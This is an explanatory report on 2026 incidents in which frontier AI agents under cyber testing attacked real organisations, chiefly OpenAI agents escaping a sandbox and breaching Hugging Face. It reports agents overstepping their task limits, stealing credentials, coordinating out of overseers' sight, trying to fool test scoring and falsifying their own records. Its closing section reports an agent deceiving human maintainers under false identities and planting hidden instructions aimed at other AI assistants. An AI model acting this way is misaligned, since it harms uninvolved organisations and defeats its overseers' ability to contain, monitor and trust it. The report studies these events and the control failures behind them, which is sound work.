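# Autonomous AI cyberattacks: are they becoming more frequent, and can frontier labs control their models?

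## What is an autonomous AI cyberattack, and what would it mean to control a model?

An autonomous AI cyberattack is an actual or attempted break-in to a computer system in which an AI model chooses and carries out most of the steps itself. In December 2025, fully autonomous attacks were still out of reach, according to Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025). In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had attacked the real systems of other organisations. All three are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, disclosed similar attempts during its testing. Nobody had asked the models to attack these real systems.

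Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, concluded from this in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the behaviour is "going to happen more and more". He added that nobody currently knows how to get rid of it. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, similarly argued in ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) that the models are now very strong and no one knows how to make them safe.

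This position combines three claims: that unsanctioned attacks have begun, that they will become more frequent, and that the labs cannot yet secure what they build. The disclosures confirm the first. OpenAI (2026), like critics of the industry, has made the second, writing in its first statement on the matter that it expected such intrusions "to become more commonplace". But the second claim could be true without the third. Attacks could become more frequent because more people run capable agents, even if every frontier lab kept firm control of its own. A lab could also have poor control of its models while ordinary security at the targets stopped most of what they tried.

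Most of the dissent is about the claim concerning the labs. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that the incidents were cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way", because people had instructed the models to hack and had built an insecure enclosure around them. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think that well-established security measures can largely control the models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI safety researchers mostly see the events as a failure to give models the right aims, and expect worse as the models improve, while security practitioners mostly see companies that skipped basic precautions.

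### Agents, flags and sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text. When it is connected to tools that let it run commands and read the results, it becomes an agent, which can work towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) uses "fully autonomous" only for operations that agents execute from end to end with minimal human input. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, came close to that. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, called it "almost entirely self-directed" in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

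Labs measure models' hacking ability with cyber evaluations, often in a format called capture the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simple example. The model plays an employee of a made-up company on a private test network, and it has to break into another machine on that network and retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag. The task doesn't prescribe a method, and the flag serves only as proof that the model got in. Other evaluations require a specific method. In ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, the agent gets a piece of software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to reach the flag (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

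Such tests normally take place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the model's actions, with limits on what code may run and what it may affect outside. The isolation is rarely complete, because an agent often needs to install software from the internet to work. OpenAI therefore let its agents download packages through an intermediary on its own network. AISI left internet access fully open for a similar reason.

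An autonomous attack does not have to be sophisticated. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a configuration mistake, and they got into real companies through weak passwords and similarly basic openings. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found a zero-day in the package intermediary and got out through it. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about when someone exploits it, so no fix exists yet.

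"Safeguards" is the term most open to misreading. When a lab releases a model to customers, it adds deployment safeguards outside the model, including filters that block dangerous requests and actions (which the labs call classifiers), standing instructions, and monitoring. Safety training shapes the model itself and stays in place when a lab switches off the filters. Some labs also keep "helpful-only" versions without safety training, but Anthropic states that it did not use those in the tests that went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the OpenAI case by three outside researchers, also found no sign that a helpful-only model was involved. For all these tests, "safeguards removed" means that the filters were off, not that anyone had removed the models' safety training.

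### Three kinds of attack

News reports tend to use "AI hacking" for quite different events. These events differ in who picked the target and what the agent was trying to achieve.

In a human-directed attack, a person picks the target and an agent does much or all of the work. Axios reported that in 2025 suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies, and broke into several. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) says that by October 2026 hackers were turning into "AI agent babysitters". The agent may work with great autonomy, but it is still doing what its user wants, so the obvious remedies are those against misuse, such as filters and pursuing the people behind the attack.

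No person chooses the victim, however, when an agent with a legitimate task attacks something outside the scope of that task because doing so looks useful. The operator may not even know there is a victim.

An agent might also attack to pursue a goal that came from neither its operator nor its task, such as copying itself to a machine its operator can't access. This is the scenario familiar from fiction and the one the word "rogue" brings to mind.

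The 2026 disclosures concern agents that overstepped an assigned task. Anthropic saw "no evidence" in its own incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI's first statement described models "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. AI companies have reasons to prefer this explanation, but AISI, which sells no model, reached much the same view of its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, the agent's basic reason for acting was to complete the challenge it had been set.

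The breach in the OpenAI incident belongs with the attacks that grew out of a task, but it is a borderline case. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and some of them stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own test to gather information for the others. The group's main projects aimed to fool the scoring system that the agents believed would judge them, so the shared goal still came from the assigned tasks. But for an individual agent, the link to anything a person had asked it to do had become very weak.

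The agents also differed in what they had reason to believe. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and for most of each run they treated the real companies as part of the simulation, though one model continued even after recognising that its target was real. OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in the attack anyway. AISI cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A mistaken agent may do the same damage as one that knowingly exceeds its limits, but better instructions are more likely to help with the mistaken agent.

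Several academics object to the word "rogue." "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American. Commenting on the OpenAI case in July, Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam told NPR that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the system had followed its instructions. His first point stands, but the second is harder to defend. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one specified flaw in its target, and that the agents discussed this restriction at length and went to enormous effort to get around it.

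### Why labs test models with the safeguards off

Labs test a model before release to find out what it can do. If the filters stay on during a hacking test, a low score could mean either that the model cannot hack or that the filters stopped it. OpenAI therefore runs these evaluations without the filters to estimate what it calls "maximal" capability, and uses the result to decide which safeguards the released model needs. To make its tests more realistic, AISI also gave the agents internet access, which a capable human attacker would have.

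Anthropic notes that testing without safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. Containment is difficult in a cyber evaluation because evaluators tell a model whose abilities nobody has yet measured to break into computers, and they remove the filters that would normally block such requests. Some of the tasks are extremely hard, and some may be impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, which would be a few hundred of the 898 in OpenAI's version. The main remaining barrier is the sandbox, which is itself software, and the agent is being tested because it may be good at finding flaws in software. Shea-Blymyer compared the arrangement to locking a student in a room with orders to do bad things, leaving for the weekend, and coming back to find the room empty.

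Testers make fictional targets look real because a test on obvious fakes would reveal little about real attacks. But once a model has seen many realistic fakes, a target's realistic appearance is weak evidence that it is real. More realistic tests therefore make the model's own judgement less reliable as a second barrier when the first one fails.

None of this was a great problem while the models were weak. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations and was too slow to revisit that judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue against treating AI as an inherently catastrophic technology, also concede that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing, before customers use the model.

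Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would likely have blocked many of the steps in the Hugging Face attack, though they did not investigate the question. If so, that is reassuring about the products on sale, but it does little to protect organisations from models being tested inside a laboratory, because those tests require the filters to be off.

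### Five questions about control

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that commentators had lumped the incidents together although different things had failed. The word "control" also lumps different things together. Specialists often use "AI control" narrowly, for security measures that restrain an agent whatever its aims, and distinguish it from "alignment", the effort to give models the right aims. Whether a lab controls its model in the ordinary sense depends on both, and on how the lab is managed. The lab must be able to do five things: contain the model, keep it on task, see what it does, stop it, and answer to outsiders for it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident groups the company's repairs under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, which correspond to the first four.

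Sandboxes and network restrictions are meant to contain the model. Among the summer's disclosures, only OpenAI's involved a model breaking out of a closed test. AISI's agents used access that AISI had deliberately left open, and did not try to escape their sandbox. Containment therefore offers little protection if its builders misjudge what it can safely let through.

Keeping the model on task is harder to engineer, because the agent must avoid anything its operators would obviously not want it to touch, including things they never thought to mention. Hobbhahn finds it telling that the labs have failed to prevent such behaviour despite "multibillion-dollar incentives" to do so. Operators can also be partly at fault. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope.

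To see what the model does, a person or program has to monitor its actions and its written reasoning (the text it produces while working out what to do). Martin considered a lack of monitoring the common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but the company didn't find them until late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. AISI noticed its case only because its general security system flagged unusual traffic leaving the building's research machines.

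AISI shut down every run within an hour of that alert, but the unsanctioned activity had been going on across several runs since 25 July, three days earlier. Being able to stop an agent therefore helps only as far as monitoring detects when to do it. It also assumes that the agent is running on machines the lab knows about. Cotra worries about a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running inside an AI company without human knowledge or permission, which the company would have no obvious way to shut down.

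Answering to outsiders means disclosure, independent inspection and liability for damage. Martin wants a system that holds the people who create agents and set their tasks responsible for what the agents do, and Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable. For now, much depends on what a lab volunteers. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues in and gave them over a thousand transcripts, but it set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The first two companies Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

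## What did OpenAI's models do to Hugging Face?

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own, unlike the first companies that Anthropic contacted. It shut the agents out on 13 July 2026 and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but it did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI was running them but did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July.

Most of what outsiders know comes from three accounts. Hugging Face published a post-mortem in late July, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report and the study by Wijk and colleagues followed on 26 August. Hugging Face used its own logs and logs it recovered from a machine the agents had taken over, while OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues used records held by OpenAI. The accounts largely agree on the course of events but differ on some numbers.

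### The test and the way out of it

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after an outage, and launched several large ExploitGym experiments. The experiments involved tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. Another was a research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to persist at difficult tasks and collaborate with other agents. OpenAI states that it never meant to release the research model and that only a small number of its staff used it.

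OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Each ran in its own container, a closed-off environment on a shared machine, with no direct route to the internet and no approved way to contact other agents. The one opening was JFrog's Artifactory, the package intermediary that OpenAI had provided in place of an internet connection. All the agents could reach it, and it had internet access so that it could fetch packages. It also did not hide one user's activity from another, so it linked the agents to each other as well as to the outside world.

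Agents in earlier runs had already broken into Artifactory, and OpenAI had replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July. Within a day of the restart, agents were online again. According to OpenAI's timeline, they reached a public bug-tracking page at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. On 9 July, two agents running on the research model separately gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their containers. One of them then tried to go online and, when OpenAI's network controls blocked it, got around them by exploiting Artifactory.

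OpenAI reported this zero-day to JFrog. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for the fixed version credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws. OpenAI's models also found flaws in Artifactory during the review that followed, so the escape did not necessarily require all eight.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory and left a note there asking for ideas. Other agents found the note and began posting their own. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it, so the record that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues has 1.2 million entries.

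### Footholds outside OpenAI

The agents were looking for anything that might help them pass ExploitGym, such as solutions or clues about the scoring. On the morning of 9 July they found an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The application hosted CyberGym, a hacking test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, and it required no login. The agents exploited it and gained full control inside the customer's container. They found nothing there that helped with their tasks, but the container gave them much freer internet access than Artifactory did. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, they used it as their base for the entire campaign. Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained secure.

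The same day, agents found leaked credentials for an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They kept stolen credentials and attack code there until 13 July. OpenAI found no sign that the agents got any further into that company's systems.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that during the Hugging Face attack its models had accessed four accounts, each on a different outside service, using credentials that were already exposed on the internet. They used one account as a relay and another for storage. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the breach. OpenAI also said that models had accessed "a few accounts" during other evaluations, but it did not name the services.

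On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Other agents spent the day trying to open accounts and asking for access to private datasets, which they got in a few cases. Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

### The breach, 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face shows visitors previews of the datasets its users upload. Production servers called workers generate these previews by opening and processing the files. Early on Saturday 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in this process. The worker that opened the dataset exposed some of its own internal files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Less than half an hour later, the production credentials were on the message board.

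Until then, only about a fifth of the agents on the board had taken part in attempts on Hugging Face. After a second agent reproduced the trick, hundreds abandoned their other work, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues put the total number of participants at about 700. A few agents acted as coordinators and assigned tasks. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI describes one that told the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset, and the others waited. But the coordination often failed. One agent complained on the board that a rival's remote-control traffic was blocking its own commands and that the rival had ignored its requests to pause.

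Shortly after 16:00 UTC, an agent exploited another flaw and ran its own commands on a worker. This was much more serious than reading files because the agents could now install a program on the workers and control them remotely. They eventually ran code on 41 workers. From one worker, they took full control of the machine it ran on, then moved on to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines that the company manages as single systems.

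Around midnight, an agent used a stolen credential to list about 54 such systems and gained read-only administrator access to one of them. In the early hours of 12 July, agents started their own programs in two other clusters. According to OpenAI, the agents had gone from access to a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board suddenly stopped running. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the agents but could not identify it. The attack continued on a smaller scale. The remaining agents still had the board's stolen credentials and shared tools, and that day they collected more credentials from workers in four cloud regions. Late that evening they connected the captured Modal container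 to Hugging Face's private company network, and shortly before 01:00 on Monday they used this connection to download source code.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. More than a quarter of the actions came before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents spent about two and a half days inside those systems and, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed one path.

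### What they took, and which model did it

The agents downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network, along with dozens of keys to outside services. They mainly sought data connected with the hacking tests. They copied a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file and a 16-megabyte archive, which they encrypted, split into five parts and uploaded to a public dataset on Hugging Face's site.

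On 13 July an agent also got into one of the company's private code repositories and submitted a change, which set off the repository's automatic checks. The change never became part of the code, and no released software contained it.

The attack hardly affected customers. According to the summary that Schneier reproduces, the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They read no customer records except technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, or with the software packages it publishes. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

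The agents did little damage compared with the access they had, partly because they had little use for most of what they could reach. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that held a key it could have used to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It noted that this was not part of its task and left the machines alone, but it kept using its stolen credentials. An intruder who wanted to destroy data or extort money might have done far more damage with the same access.

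Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the affected credentials, and it began replacing a wider set of credentials as a precaution. It brought in outside forensic specialists and advised its users to change their access tokens.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol the other 5 per cent. Agents running on the research model worked out the main route into Hugging Face and carried the attack through to the clusters.

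Sol's agents had a smaller role. One reproduced the exploit for running commands on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine, but Hugging Face's systems blocked most of its attempts to go further. Another used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset, and a third copied a few private rows into a public dataset. Sol's agents could draw on the research model's discoveries, so it is unclear whether Sol could have found a way in by itself. But their actions show that a model already on sale, with its filters off, would join such an attack and could carry out parts of it.

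### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals in that system revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week". The improvements it lists include an alarm that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had got in on a Saturday morning, so the weekend probably delayed the defenders. On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and contacted Modal, which shut them out of the captured container.

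Hugging Face used its own AI agents to read the attackers' log and work out what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own machines). Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

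Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), it appeared to be one of the first documented cases of its kind. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was used. It considered a commercial model whose user had got past the safeguards, or an open-weight model without restrictions. It did not mention the possibility that the attack came from a frontier lab's own test.

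OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents were still running. On 13 July some of them had broken into Artifactory again and stolen the key it uses to sign administrator passes. On 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found that key among files left over from the earlier activity and used it to make themselves administrators.

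At 12:03 UTC that day, six days after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI treats the agents' actions against its own systems as separate from the Hugging Face attack, but without the alert they set off, the company might have taken longer to discover its part in that attack.

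On 20 July, OpenAI investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the storage account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so. It had replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in, and had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

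On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" as the models involved. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the pre-release model was an internal research prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

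### How the outside researchers worked

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The agreement listed seven questions on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had and how they reasoned. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

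The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, largely because their material was incomplete. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts, which record what individual agents did and thought, by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this selection covered, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and at first the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30 per cent of the attack activity.

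For the third visit, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 of the two models' ExploitGym transcripts that matched a simple search for the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The researchers repeated their test on a new sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They believe the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

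OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The researchers therefore did not examine the break-ins of 19 July or how the behaviour had developed during training. The agreement also excluded the question of whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face. The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not query the research model, because OpenAI had made it inaccessible.

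OpenAI had a right to redact, which it used to remove some figures and technical details, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

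Nobody could have read the transcripts in six days, so the researchers left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it. The mistakes they caught included a draft chart that left out a large amount of data and an agent's made-up differences between two groups of transcripts.

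Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers worry this made the agents' conduct look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. They did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

This makes the figure of 700 attackers less certain than the others, because it depends on Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing. The figure of 1,200 agents on the board matches a plain text search, and the count of messages and files comes mostly from searching for fixed patterns.

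### Where the numbers differ

OpenAI's technical report measures the attack mainly by what the agents reached and took: 41 workers, one machine under full control, and four code repositories. The report is much less clear about how many agents took part. Estimates of that number come from Wijk and colleagues.

The two accounts also differ on the credentials that an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 with permission to write to Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two that worked. OpenAI's figure is probably better, because Wijk and colleagues concentrated on behaviour and relied on the companies for some technical details of the attack. They did not see OpenAI's report before both came out, so they could not check their number against it. OpenAI commented on several of their drafts, but the difference remained.

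Hugging Face's summary describes a single attacker, "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues found hundreds of agents. Agents that shared credentials and tools and worked from one captured container may well have looked like one intruder to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions includes only those it could recover, largely from logs on that container. Some agents reached Hugging Face by other routes, including through Artifactory, so the true number was probably higher.

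## What did Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Meta find?

OpenAI's admission of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and some transcripts looked suspicious at once, so Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in six runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

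All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for several frontier labs before release. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, because Anthropic believed that the machines were offline. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed and a "misunderstanding" between them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the sandbox had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on how the tests should run. If that is right, Irregular included internet access deliberately, and Anthropic wrote its prompt without knowing this.

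### Anthropic's three incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Irregular's scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into the production database of a medium-sized company. The company was fictional, but its name matched a real web domain that Irregular had overlooked. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

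In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's systems were real. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of the four. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the instructions gave the target's name and its addresses on Irregular's own network. The model therefore had some means of telling the simulated company from an unrelated website, which makes its failure to stop harder to excuse.

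Claude Mythos 5 broke into a company without knowing that the company existed. In its scenario, it found what looked like a fictional company's setup guide, which told new employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist, so Mythos 5 decided to publish one containing hidden malicious code, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it.

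To publish it, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It could not find a free phone number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. Eventually it found a free email provider that worked.

The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code sent that company's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

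Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was fake, because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates for its connections and took a system date in 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. The certificates and the date were both genuine. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors. Anthropic concedes that the model's conduct fell short regardless of what it believed, and thinks a human participant would probably have realised that the package was going onto the real PyPI.

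Only an unnamed internal research model stopped on its own. It could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets online and broke into one company's web application using well-known, basic methods. It later detected that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, inferred that the target was real, and ended the attack.

The research model was also the newest of the three. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight, because each model faced a different scenario and different clues, and the research model reconsidered only after breaking into a stranger's system.

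Anthropic has since become more critical of its models. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed Anthropic's operational security but added two alignment problems: the models' tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also checked its recent internal evaluations and found that no model had broken out of a sandbox. Models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but without compromising any outside system.

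### The case Anthropic missed

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which it had missed in its first search. It dates from January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

According to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026), the model accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried to stop seven more times, then looked for other routes and found the same path to the internet that the research model later used.

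The model reached a third party's machine and stated that it believed the machine was part of the exercise. It found a password there and made itself administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

The test software failed worse in this incident than in the other three, because it kept running an agent that had tried eight times to quit. The incident also makes the July review less reassuring. Anthropic has since extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, but its first search covered far fewer and still missed one. Reuters reports that the company has notified all the affected parties.

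### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular had also tested other labs' models. On 29 July it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had made much the same mistake as Opus 4.7. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on 4 August without naming the model. According to the prompt, the model was offline. But it came across a real website with the fictional target's name, treated it as part of the simulation and exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular has found no impact beyond the site's own data.

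Meta's case became public a day later. Citing people familiar with the matter, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the intrusion, and a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model had then exploited a security flaw in another company's service, much as the other labs' models had done.

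Meta said it was investigating, but it did not name the company. It is unknown whether Muse Spark recognised that its target was real. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and monitoring, and how it authorises weaker safeguards for tests. Irregular told Reuters that the incident was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no escape from a sandbox (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

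The three labs' models may have attacked the same victim. Irregular writes that different models attacked the domain with the matching name, and that one strayed to a site with a similar name. Adding up the labs' disclosures could therefore overstate the number of organisations harmed. Irregular also argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the site lacked several common protections and most frontier models found it easy to exploit. That is a fair point about hacking skill, but models from separate companies also made the same error of judgement, so one lab's training can't explain it.

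The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects sharp criticism of Irregular's account. Irregular gave no total number of incidents and argued that the labs' disclosures were "not materially separate" because they stemmed from a single scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a "shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's account supports him, since it describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. Irregular discusses only the one with the matching name in detail.

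Irregular states that it made sure the victims were told, so The Record's further criticism that Irregular did not say whether it had notified them seems mistaken.

Irregular says the incidents went unnoticed because they were rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and often happened hundreds of steps into a run. Hacking tests also fill logs with suspicious activity, so ordinary alarms go off all the time. Justin Elze of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, was unimpressed: "this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

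### The UK institute's open internet test

Unlike Irregular's customers, AISI had opened its test to the internet on purpose and did not tell its agents they were offline. To compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking tests, it ran seven models on them 122 times in total. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but it didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed.

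AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the behaviour was less widespread than the total suggests.

That agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its task. It found an open-source project that it appears to have mistaken for part of the exercise, and proposed a change containing malicious code, presented as a fix for a crash. To get the change accepted, it researched the project's two maintainers, invented several identities, emailed both maintainers under false names, and endorsed its own work from a second account. It also left hidden instructions intended to make other people's AI coding assistants run the malicious code.

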